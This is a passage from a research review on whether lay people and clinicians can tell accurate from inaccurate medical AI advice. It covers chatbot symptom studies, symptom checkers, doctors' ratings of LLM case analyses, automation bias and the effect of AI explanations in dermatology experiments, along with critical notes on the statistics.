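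The models scored about 26 percentage points lower in conversation than when they were given the full scenarios. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant wrote about severe stomach pains but left out where they were and how often they came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones.

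Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. In a 1975 study cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the diagnosis eventually accepted for 66 of 80 new patients. A chatbot that answers the first message without asking any questions misses much of that information.

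The best-known example is a pair of conversations with GPT-4o about a headache. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, quotes both. One participant described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light, and the chatbot suggested a migraine or tension headache, rest in a dark room and a painkiller. The other described the same symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly and was "the worst headache ever". The chatbot correctly told this person to seek emergency care for a possible brain haemorrhage or meningitis.

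The messages would look nearly identical to a lay reader, but a sudden onset is one of the first things a doctor would ask about, because it points to bleeding. GPT-4o responded sensibly when a message included that detail, but it made the mistake of reassuring the first participant without asking whether the headache had started suddenly. The participant could not have noticed this, because the reply was polite, plausible and suited to the message.

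More of the loss came after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition. It did so in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about a third of final answers contained a relevant condition, so participants left out the right suggestion in at least half of those conversations. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, less than five percentage points better than picking from the suggestions at random.

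Some participants judged the chatbot's advice by how it sounded. One explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others did better; one held back some details and used them to check whether the chatbot's suggestions fitted.

The researchers also had an LLM play the patient and consult the same chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. Scores on medical exam questions predicted people's performance equally poorly. A developer who tests a health chatbot only with exams or simulated patients will therefore probably overestimate how much it helps real patients.

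### What the participants thought of the chatbots

After the task, Bean and colleagues asked participants how confident they were and whether they would recommend LLMs to friends and family. People were more confident about the urgency of a case when they had judged it correctly. But the GPT-4o group was significantly more likely than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical purposes, even though it had named relevant conditions less often. The Llama 3 and Command R+ groups didn't differ from the control group in how likely they were to recommend LLMs.

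Nobody told GPT-4o's users the right answers, so they had no reason to know that a search engine would have helped them more. People using a chatbot at home are in much the same position, unless they later see a doctor.

The Oxford experiment measured use, so it can show that these chatbots didn't help people more than their usual sources. But nobody rated the individual suggestions, so it can't show why participants dropped the right ones. Participants may have distrusted them or forgotten them by the time they wrote their answers. Shekar and colleagues had a rating for each answer, so they could test whether trust tracks accuracy, but they didn't measure behaviour, and people who say they would follow an answer may not do it.

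Bean's participants were also paid £2.25 to judge imaginary illnesses. Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out in The Star that people may behave differently when they ask about their own health. Someone with a real headache knows how it started and has a strong motive to read the reply carefully. The experiment used older models, too. OpenAI told the newspaper that current ChatGPT models answer health questions much better than the one tested, and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

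### A program that asks the questions

Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, got a much better result with real symptoms in *SymptomAI*. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit app users in the United States described their symptoms to a research program running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The app randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the program. One let the user lead the conversation, as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four kept asking for more information, using either doctors' standard questions or questions the program chose.

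At the end, the program listed possible conditions. For participants who had also reported a doctor's diagnosis, the researchers checked whether that diagnosis was among the program's top five. It was in 77.5% of cases for the versions with standard questions and 72.1% for those with free questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy averaged 27.6% higher in the four versions that questioned users than in the one that let users lead.

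Three family physicians then reviewed 517 of the conversations. For each conversation, two of them read the transcript and wrote their own lists of five conditions, and the third compared the lists without knowing who had written them. The program's lists were significantly more accurate than the physicians', with an odds ratio of 2.56. The physicians had only the transcripts, though, and might have done better if they had asked their own questions.

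Participants reported their own diagnoses and could have misremembered them. Some already had a diagnosis before they used the program, and a person who knows she has gout will probably describe it more like a textbook than someone with an unexplained sore toe. Even so, an advantage for the questioning versions is convincing, because participants were randomly assigned to a version.

This result is compatible with the Oxford one, because Breda and colleagues scored the program's list, while Bean and colleagues scored what the user concluded. A program that asks good questions can recover much of the information that users leave out. But a user given a list of five conditions still has to decide which to take seriously, and Bean's participants did that badly when given two.

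### Satisfaction and accuracy in symptom checkers

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, tested how people respond to advice when someone else has fully described the symptoms. In March 2024, 600 people in Germany each read one of 27 cases based on real patients' own descriptions and decided whether the patient needed emergency care, a doctor or only self-care. They then saw the result either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada had given for that case, and decided again.

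| Correct decisions | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%. Copying its advice every time would have raised participants' score by about 17 points, and they achieved roughly two-thirds of that gain. ChatGPT's advice made no difference. A review of 19 studies by Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, put accuracy on such decisions at 57.8% to 76.0% for LLMs and 47.3% to 62.4% for lay people. If ChatGPT's accuracy was within the LLM range, participants missed a chance to improve.

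Interviews with 24 other people suggest some reasons. They considered Ada trustworthy because it drew on medical knowledge, and some worried about what ChatGPT had learned from. Some criticised generic replies or felt overwhelmed by too much information. Here people put more trust in the tool that helped more. However, every symptom checker can claim to draw on medical knowledge, and in the review their accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%. The interviewees also tended to accept recommendations that matched their own knowledge or experience, but this check can't reveal a mistake that the user and the tool share.

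Ada's accuracy also depended heavily on the task. It improved decisions about where to seek care, but in the German clinic study both Ada and Rheport were little better than guessing at identifying inflammatory rheumatic disease. Patients called Rheport helpful much more often than Ada, though Rheport's answers were no more accurate. Rheport's questions are all about rheumatic diseases, so they may have seemed more relevant to these patients.

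## Do doctors' ratings of an AI match its diagnostic accuracy?

In recent experiments, doctors ranked AI tools roughly in order of accuracy. They also told right answers from wrong ones better than lay people did, but they still accepted many of the wrong ones. Doctors should judge medical advice better than the lay readers in Shekar and colleagues' experiments, who rated accurate answers only slightly above inaccurate ones. Doctors know more medicine and can usually work out their own answer to compare with the tool's.

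### Nine analyses of each case

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, asked 37 physicians to judge how well LLMs and doctors had worked through nine cases. For each case, a senior specialist, a junior specialist and a doctor from another field questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, and wrote down a diagnosis, their reasoning and a treatment plan. Six LLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-V3, did the same. The team then put the nine analyses of each case into a uniform style.

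The simulated patient gave test results only on request, so the diagnosis depended heavily on which tests a model asked for. In one case the patient had abdominal pain, swelling and repeated vomiting. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for a CT scan and blood tests, which showed a severely inflamed pancreas, and diagnosed severe acute pancreatitis. DeepSeek-V3 asked for an ultrasound and a blood count, and diagnosed the gallstones and inflamed gallbladder they showed. The physicians ranked Gemini's analysis highest and DeepSeek's lowest. DeepSeek's diagnosis fitted all the results it had requested, but it had stopped requesting tests too soon.

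About 20 physicians judged each case, ranking the nine analyses from best to worst and scoring each one from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions. For diagnostic accuracy, a 1 meant a severe misdiagnosis, a 3 meant a wrong diagnosis in the right direction, and a 5 meant a completely correct diagnosis.

### From rankings to a score

Xu and colleagues wanted one number for how capable the physicians thought each model was, and they let the rankings determine how much each dimension should count. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which works on pairs:

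1. Split each ranking into pairs. Nine analyses make 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 pairs, and in each pair the physician preferred one analysis.
2. Give each analysis a total, S, which is a weighted sum of its seven scores. In the usual form of the model, the probability that a physician prefers A to B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B)), so a bigger gap between the totals makes the preference more certain.
3. Find the seven weights that best predict the physicians' actual preferences.
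4. Average the totals for each LLM over all its analyses. This is its Perceived Capability Score.

The team fitted the weights on 70% of the data, and those weights correctly ordered 86% of the pairs in the rest. However, each ranking came from the same physician who gave the scores, so this mostly shows that physicians' scores agreed with their own rankings.

A separate model estimated how strongly each dimension was linked to rank, while also allowing for differences between physicians, cases and analysts. The coefficients are negative because the best rank is 1.

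| Dimension | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Perceived clinical acceptability | −0.58 |
| Logic of the questions to the patient | −0.44 |
| Accuracy of the diagnosis | −0.36 |
| Soundness of the reasoning | −0.33 |
| Completeness of the treatment | −0.26 |
| Completeness of the diagnosis | −0.23 |
| Appropriateness of the treatment | −0.18 |

Acceptability is an overall judgement that covers the coherence of the reasoning, the feasibility of the plan and awareness of risk, and a wrong diagnosis will usually lower it. Some of the influence of accuracy is therefore included in the acceptability coefficient, so the larger coefficient for acceptability is weak evidence that doctors care more about whether an answer seems workable than whether it is right. The gap between the two coefficients is also only about twice its standard error, and less than that if the two estimates are negatively correlated,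 as estimates for overlapping scores tend to be. The team interviewed 11 other physicians to choose the dimensions, and at least two of them said that a correct diagnosis mattered most.

The physicians also disagreed with one another. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, ranged from 0.39 to 0.67 across the nine cases. With 20 physicians per case, the average correlation between two physicians' rankings follows from it:

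average correlation = (20 × W − 1) ÷ 19

This gives about 0.36 for the most disputed case and 0.65 for the least disputed. The most disputed case was a common heart condition, so rarity wasn't the only cause of disagreement. If a hospital asks one doctor to rank several models, a colleague may rank them differently.

### A curve through six points

Xu and colleagues compared the capability scores with the models' results on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark built from real clinical cases, where they counted a model as correct only if its first diagnosis was right. Models that did better on the benchmark generally got higher capability scores, but the gains shrank among the best performers. The team's smoothed curve accounted for 97% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.97).

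That number is not very informative because there were only six models. The smoothing method fits each stretch of the curve to nearby points, here about four of the six, so it would come close to almost any six points. A straight line had an R² of 0.90, or a correlation of about 0.95. With six points, the plausible range for that correlation is roughly 0.59 to 0.99. The upward trend is therefore probably real, but one or two models could easily have produced the flattening at the top.

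The physicians' ranking of the human analysts also supports the upward trend. Senior specialists ranked just behind the two best models, junior specialists in the middle, and doctors working outside their field last.

The physicians ranked the models differently from the benchmark mainly because the benchmark ignores much of what doctors care about. Xu and colleagues shuffled the physicians' scores among the models, one dimension at a time and 10,000 times per dimension, and counted how often the physicians' ranking moved substantially closer to the benchmark's. This happened 8,065 times for clinical acceptability and only 147 times for diagnostic accuracy. One physician objected that a model had recommended large amounts of fluid for a patient with heart failure and a kidney injury, whose heart couldn't have handled it. A model can make that mistake and still get full marks on DiagnosisArena,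 so a doctor who gives a low rating may still have recognized that the diagnosis was right.

The physicians in Xu's study saw reference answers beside each analysis, which doctors in a clinic don't have. They could see at once that DeepSeek had missed the pancreatitis. Without the reference, a doctor would have read a coherent argument for gallbladder disease, supported by an ultrasound. The study therefore shows what doctors value when they know the right answer, but not whether they would have noticed the error without the reference.

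### Judging answers without the key

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether doctors' ratings of an AI match its accuracy. The assistant in the study, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians in dermatology first answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Nobody told them which answers were right. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% after seeing CORA's answers.

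Judging the passages amounts to rating each answer. For 192 questions, three physicians gave verdicts and the team took the majority view. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Physicians' verdict on the passages | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 143 | 11 |
| None supports the answer | 25 | 13 |

The physicians found support for 85% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones. If ties count as half, a randomly chosen right answer would get a better verdict than a randomly chosen wrong one about 70% of the time. The equivalent figure for Shekar's lay readers was 56%, but the comparison is rough because they rated trust on a five-point scale.

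Doctors do track accuracy from answer to answer, but they missed 11 of CORA's 24 errors. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had started out right, doctors who saw no support for CORA's answer abandoned their own in 2 of 25 cases, while those who thought a passage supported it did so in 15 of 23. These numbers are small, and seeing support may not have caused the change, because doctors who were already unsure of their answers may have been more likely to see support for CORA's.

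### Confidence can rise without accuracy

Researchers more often ask clinicians how confident they feel than what they think of each AI answer. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, which charts a patient's risk over time and lists the factors behind it. Sixteen clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics worked with and without it. With AICare they felt significantly more confident and found the work less demanding, but their diagnostic accuracy stayed about the same. A group of 16 is too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

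In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who used an LLM were more accurate and more confident than those who used other resources. They had the correct diagnosis among their top five in 91.2% of cases, compared with 47.1%, and their average confidence was 7, compared with 6.1. Confidence differed much less than accuracy, so it was a poor guide to how much help the students without an LLM needed. A review, *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, describes a study in which adding explanations to an AI's output made clinicians more confident but no more accurate than the output alone.

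Doctors' ratings of a whole tool seem to match its accuracy somewhat better. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, the Medsys AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors could name up to three conditions, and they included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. They also rated the assistant highly for usefulness and satisfaction, which agreed with the gain in accuracy. But the doctors couldn't look anything up, with or without the assistant, which probably inflated its benefit, and one member of the research team works for the company that makes it. The doctors also rated it only once, after their last case, so the ratings can't show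 whether they knew which suggestions were good.

Clinicians can quickly lose trust in an inaccurate tool. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 94 radiographers and students X-ray examinations of arms and hands, along with the output of an AI that was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations. Each participant saw three, so about five in six would have seen at least one wrong diagnosis. Their trust fell during the study, even though they weren't told the correct diagnoses. Losing trust in this AI was appropriate, but the researchers didn't test a good AI for comparison. Trust might also have fallen after an occasional mistake by a good one, as it did in Dietvorst's forecasting experiments.

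### When the AI did better alone

In early experiments, doctors with access to an excellent AI tool did worse than the tool did alone, which suggests that they couldn't reliably recognise its good answers. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians up to six difficult cases in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

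The physicians may have failed to recognise good advice from GPT-4, or may not have received any. Goh and colleagues had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 and suggest that the physicians' less refined questions may have produced worse answers.

That explanation can't apply to a radiology experiment in which the AI needed no instructions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026; working paper 2023) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probability of each abnormality. They measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but seeing its estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average. The participants moved towards the AI's estimates, which helped when they were uncertain and did harm when they were confident.

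Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same image. Suppose 10% of a radiologist's patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. She sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, making them 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. The AI's estimate, taken alone, would also multiply the odds by four. If she combines the two, she gets 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, she has counted it twice, and the right figure is still close to 31%.

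Later studies have found more benefit. Cusacovich and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' decisions about patient care, and more recent work suggesting that gains depend on training or on how the doctor and the tool work together. CORA raised physicians' accuracy by 12 points, though some of that may have come from thinking about each question twice. Physicians using CORA did no better than CORA alone.

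*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned how good the software was, or they may have started checking its findings less carefully. Patient deaths didn't change, which is reassuring, but deaths are too coarse a measure to show which explanation is right. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings and others hardly any, so unless their patients were very different, some must have trusted the software too much or too little.

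### Agreement as a yardstick

Clinicians often judge a tool by whether it agrees with them. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of software that sorts chest X-rays, doctors gained confidence when its results matched their own reading or the radiologist's report. This is a reasonable way to compare tools, as long as the doctor is right more often than not. Suppose she is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and her mistakes have nothing to do with the tool's. She will agree with it whenever both are right or both are wrong:

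agreement = 0.7 × tool's accuracy + 0.3 × (1 − tool's accuracy)

Suppose a doctor is right on 70% of yes-or-no diagnoses, and her errors are independent of the AI's. She will agree with a tool that is right 57% of the time, like the one Rainey and colleagues used, on 53% of cases, with an 80% tool on 62%, and with a 90% tool on 66%. Over 100 cases, she has a fair chance of noticing that the first tool is worse than the others. Chance variation would easily hide the four-point gap between the two better tools, although the 80% tool makes twice as many mistakes. Doctors' ratings can therefore separate poor tools from good ones, but they are much less useful for choosing between good ones.

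A doctor's agreement with a tool is a worse guide to whether a single answer is right, because doctors and tools make some of the same mistakes. Cusacovich and colleagues recorded the Medsys assistant's suggestions even when they hid them from the doctors. In the consultations where its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors who couldn't see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. A doctor who checked the assistant against her own opinion would have taken those errors for correct answers. When she and the tool disagree, she needs other evidence to tell which of them is right. CORA's physicians had passages to read, which is probably one reason they did better than lay readers.

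Clinicians may also have more confidence in answers they can easily check. In *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, 54 of 56 clinicians felt more confident when fracture-detection software found a fracture, but only 32 felt more confident in ruling one out when it found none. A clinician can check a reported fracture by looking at the spot the software marked, but confirming that there is no fracture means searching the whole image again. Trusting positive results more than negative ones may suit that software, but it would be a mistake with the bleed detector in Del Gaizo's network, where about four in five alarms were false and more than 99% of negative results were correct.

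## Who follows a wrong answer, and do explanations help?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Some physicians who used CORA showed this bias when they gave up right answers for the system's wrong ones. Many developers hope that explanations will reduce the problem by letting users spot bad reasoning and reject the answer, but a plausible explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

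### The skin experiment

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with lay people, doctors and medical students (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 2025). This study is separate from the one in which physicians ranked nine analyses of each case. The preprint came out in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

The 623 lay people each decided whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. Half of the photographs in the pool showed melanomas, and half showed dark skin. An AI also gave an answer for each photograph, and the researchers chose each person's 12 so that the AI was right on exactly 10.

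The 153 primary care doctors and 320 medical students had a harder task. They typed their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with no list to choose from. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea, or a rare lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right on 9.5 of the 12 on average.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to see one of four things:

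- the AI's answer and its confidence, with no explanation;
- the answer with a heat map of the areas that influenced it;
- the answer with similar photographs that had the same diagnosis;
- the answer with a few written reasons from GPT-4V, an LLM that can also read images.

A separate image-reading model made the diagnoses, and the researchers then asked GPT-4V to explain each one, whether it was right or wrong. In one case the image-reading model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's reasons included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Because GPT-4V wrote reasons for every diagnosis it received, the presence of reasons was little evidence that a diagnosis was correct, and readers had to judge whether the reasons fitted the photograph.

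The team also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. About half judged each photograph alone, then saw the answer and could change their minds. The others saw the answer from the start, and the researchers then hid it and asked them to reconsider.

### What explanations did to lay people

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with the AI. Nearly all of the gain came from moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The AI therefore reduced false alarms but hardly helped people find cancer.

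| Shown with the AI's answer | Change when AI was right (points) | Change when AI was wrong (points) | Overall change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM's written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written reasons had the largest effect in both directions, but the evidence that they differed from the bare answer is modest. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). Neither the extra gain when the AI was right (p = 0.18) nor the extra loss when it was wrong (p = 0.11) was significant. Only the two effects combined were significant, making the gap between a right AI and a wrong one about 11 points wider with written reasons than with the bare answer (p = 0.03).

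At first glance, lay people seem more easily led by the AI's wrong answers than by its right ones, since they lost 21 points and gained only 13. But they had more room to fall. Suppose that people were right on 70% of the photographs before they saw the AI's answer, whether or not the AI was right about them. When the AI was right, only the 30% who were wrong had reason to switch. When it was wrong, the 70% who were right disagreed with it. The changes in accuracy then imply these net rates of switching to the AI's answer:

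| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 8.6 ÷ 30 ≈ 29% | 14.6 ÷ 70 ≈ 21% |
| LLM's written reasons | 13.4 ÷ 30 ≈ 45% | 21.1 ÷ 70 ≈ 30% |

On this assumption, people who disagreed with the AI were somewhat more likely to switch when it was right. Written reasons made them about one and a half times as likely to switch, whether it was right or wrong. This is roughly what we would expect if the reasons made every answer more persuasive but did little to help people tell good answers from bad ones. The true starting accuracy was probably lower on the photographs the AI got wrong, which would narrow the difference between the two columns.

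Whether written reasons help overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the bare answer, they added 4.8 points when it was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong, so they break even when:

accuracy = 6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 58%

Above that accuracy, the average user does better with written reasons, and this AI was right 83% of the time. The calculation assumes that people would respond the same way to a less accurate AI, but they might come to distrust it. An average gain also doesn't help a person whose melanoma the AI called a mole.

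Lay people using the AI scored below the 83% they would have got by always copying its answers. They followed too many of its wrong answers and too few of its right ones, so telling them to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would fix one problem and worsen the other.

Lay people also judged the written reasons poorly. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written reasons still raised lay people's accuracy significantly more than poor heat maps or poorly matched photographs did. When the AI was wrong, people's confidence matched their accuracy less well with written reasons than with the other kinds of help. Similarly, lay readers in Shekar's experiment rated inaccurate medical answers almost as highly as accurate ones.

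### Do doctors resist the AI's mistakes?

Xu and colleagues concluded that doctors were resilient, because their accuracy changed by about two points at most when the AI was wrong, and none of the changes was significant.

Doctors had very little accuracy to lose, though. Alone, they put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, because they had only a photograph and some conditions were hard to recognise. About 76 doctors gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, and each saw two or three wrong AI answers, about 190 in total. If they started with the right diagnosis in 11.5% of those cases, they had only about 22 right answers to give up.

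Even if those doctors had been as easy to mislead as lay people, the experiment could hardly have detected it. Averaged over the four kinds of help, lay people lost 17 points when the AI was wrong, or about a quarter of their right answers if they started at 70%. Doctors who lost the same share of 22 answers would have lost five or six, which is about three points.

Accuracy also doesn't show when a doctor swaps one wrong diagnosis for another. Suppose the photograph shows Lyme disease, the doctor thinks it is eczema, and the AI wrongly suggests pityriasis rosea. If she changes her answer to pityriasis rosea, she has followed a wrong answer, but her score stays at zero. This couldn't happen in the lay experiment because there were only two choices, so anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer had been right before. A better measure for doctors would be the share of wrong AI answers that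 they adopted. The team collected every typed diagnosis and offers its data to other researchers, so someone could calculate that share.

Doctors also made limited use of the AI's right answers. With its help, they put the correct diagnosis first in 33% of cases, while the AI was right in about 80%. So when the AI was right, they put its answer first at most about four times in ten. Their lists of three included the correct diagnosis about 60% of the time, up from 16% when they worked alone. Many doctors apparently added the AI's suggestion to their lists without ranking it first. Doctors who are cautious with every suggestion will resist the wrong ones, but they will also lose the benefit of many right ones.

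Doctors' first-choice accuracy rose least with the LLM's written reasons, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the bare answer, but this difference wasn't significant either. The reasons may have helped in another way. The correlation between doctors' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI, a significant difference. This correlation seems to compare doctors with one another, so it suggests that more confident doctors were more accurate, but it doesn't show that individual doctors felt less sure about the cases they got wrong.

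The doctors' gains also depended on an AI that performed better than it normally would. The model's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the diseases) was only 48% on the four main diseases, but the researchers selected photographs so that doctors would see it succeed about 80% of the time. Xu and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which an AI that was 84% accurate narrowed the gap between doctors' accuracy on light and dark skin, and one that was 47% accurate widened it. Without the selection, Xu and colleagues' model would have been closer to the less accurate AI.

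### Students and the most deferential users

Doctors and lay people did different tasks, which makes them hard to compare, but the medical students did the same task as doctors and deferred to the AI more. The researchers counted people as deferential if they were never right on a case that the AI got wrong. After adjusting for skin knowledge, experience and other traits, they found that the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 points higher among people who knew less about skin disease (p = 0.005).

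On a hard task, that definition can count people as deferential even if they ignored the AI. A doctor who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has a 0.885 × 0.885 ≈ 78% chance of getting both cases wrong where the AI is wrong, so she will probably count as deferential. In the lay task, a person who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would have only a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% chance of counting as deferential. The students' higher share may therefore show mostly that they knew less dermatology.

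The same problem affects the finding that the most deferential users scored lowest without help. Among lay people, deferential participants scored 65.8% alone and the others 72.5%. But the unaided score included the two photographs on which the AI was wrong. Someone who got both wrong at first lost 2 of the 12 photographs, or about 17 percentage points, and also counted as deferential if she didn't change her answers. Part of the gap therefore comes from how deference was defined.

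*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence that beginners are easy to mislead. In this randomised trial of 111 novice medical students, misleading AI explanations significantly lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Unlike the lay people in the skin experiment, these students showed no clear benefit to offset the harm.

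On this evidence, knowledge probably protects people from following wrong answers to some extent, but far from completely. CORA's physicians knew a good deal of dermatology and still accepted many of its wrong answers.

### From the preprint to *Nature Medicine*

The published version is retitled *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, but its main figures are the same. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same lay results and the same 17.7 and 25.8 points for doctors, and notes that the difference for doctors wasn't significant.

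The universities' announcements are less careful. Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reported that clinicians performed best with only the AI's prediction, but didn't mention that this could be due to chance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* stated that physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". The preprint doesn't support such a steady relationship. Among doctors and students combined, those with 10 to 20 years of experience were significantly less deferential than those with one to three, but those with five to 10 years or more than 20 were not.

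### What users say about explanations

Many users like explanations and believe they make AI safer. Seitenov, Bekbussinova and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Explainable AI Improve Trust and Transparency in Medical Diagnosis Systems*, surveyed 30 medical, dental and pharmacy students aged 18 to 27. The students gave an average of 4.47 out of 5 to the statement that they trust AI more when it comes with explanations, and 4.07 to the statement that explanations make diagnosis safer. Students who felt they understood explainable AI better also trusted AI-assisted decisions more (r = 0.48).

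With only 30 people, the plausible range for that correlation runs from about 0.14 to 0.72. Students rated their understanding and their trust on the same questionnaire, so common method bias may have inflated the correlation. They also rated explanations in general and did not have to judge whether a particular one was right. In Teng's trial, similar students saw actual explanations, and the misleading ones made them less accurate, so students can believe that explanations make diagnosis safer and still be misled by a bad one.

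Specialists seem to benefit more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from the CORA one, 76 dermatologists judged 16 magnified images of melanomas and moles while a camera or tracking device followed their eyes. They first saw the images with only an AI's diagnosis, and later with explanations that named and marked the features dermatologists look for. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a significant difference.

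The gain was less than half an image per dermatologist, and 34 of them improved while 20 got worse. The explanations always came in the second phase, so some dermatologists may have improved partly because they had seen the images before. The researchers doubt this because radiologists remember medical images poorly, but a random order would have tested it. Even with explanations, the dermatologists scored a little below the AI's 86.5% on the larger set that the images came from.

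Their eye movements show that they looked more at a case when they disagreed with the AI. When it gave a diagnosis without an explanation, they fixed their gaze on the case 14.2 times on average if they agreed and 19.6 times if they disagreed. Each fixation lasted about 0.3 seconds, so the extra looking took under two seconds. With explanations, they looked more in both situations, and the gap was similar. Perhaps disagreement made them look harder, or perhaps looking harder led them to disagree. Either way, they looked less carefully when they agreed with the AI, including when both were wrong.

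An earlier study from the same research group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations significantly raised dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses. Their accuracy also rose, but not significantly. The explanations may have improved diagnosis, but trust ratings alone can't show whether they did.

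### Matching trust to accuracy

Researchers have several ideas for helping people follow right answers and reject wrong ones. The skin experiment directly tested one, which is to have people make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer.

Final accuracy was almost the same whether people judged first or saw the AI's answer first, both for lay people (p = 0.65) and for doctors (p = 0.57). The order may still have affected how people reached their answers. Among lay people, the deferential share was 7 to 10 points higher with the AI first for each of the four kinds of help, but none of these differences was significant after adjustment. Each test used only about a quarter of the sample, and since all four differences were in the same direction, a single pooled test would probably have been significant. The evidence is weaker for doctors. With written reasons, their deferential share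 was 19 points higher when the AI came first, but this shrank to 12 after adjustment and could be chance (p = 0.15). With the bare answer there was no difference.

Xu and colleagues call this "clear evidence" for letting clinicians judge first, and Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as finding "particularly strong deference" among physicians who saw written reasons first. Both claims are stronger than the test results support. Judging first is still a sensible precaution, because it doesn't appear to reduce accuracy and it records what the doctor thought before the AI influenced her. Zewe describes a variant in which the user gives a hypothesis and the AI then points out other conditions to consider.

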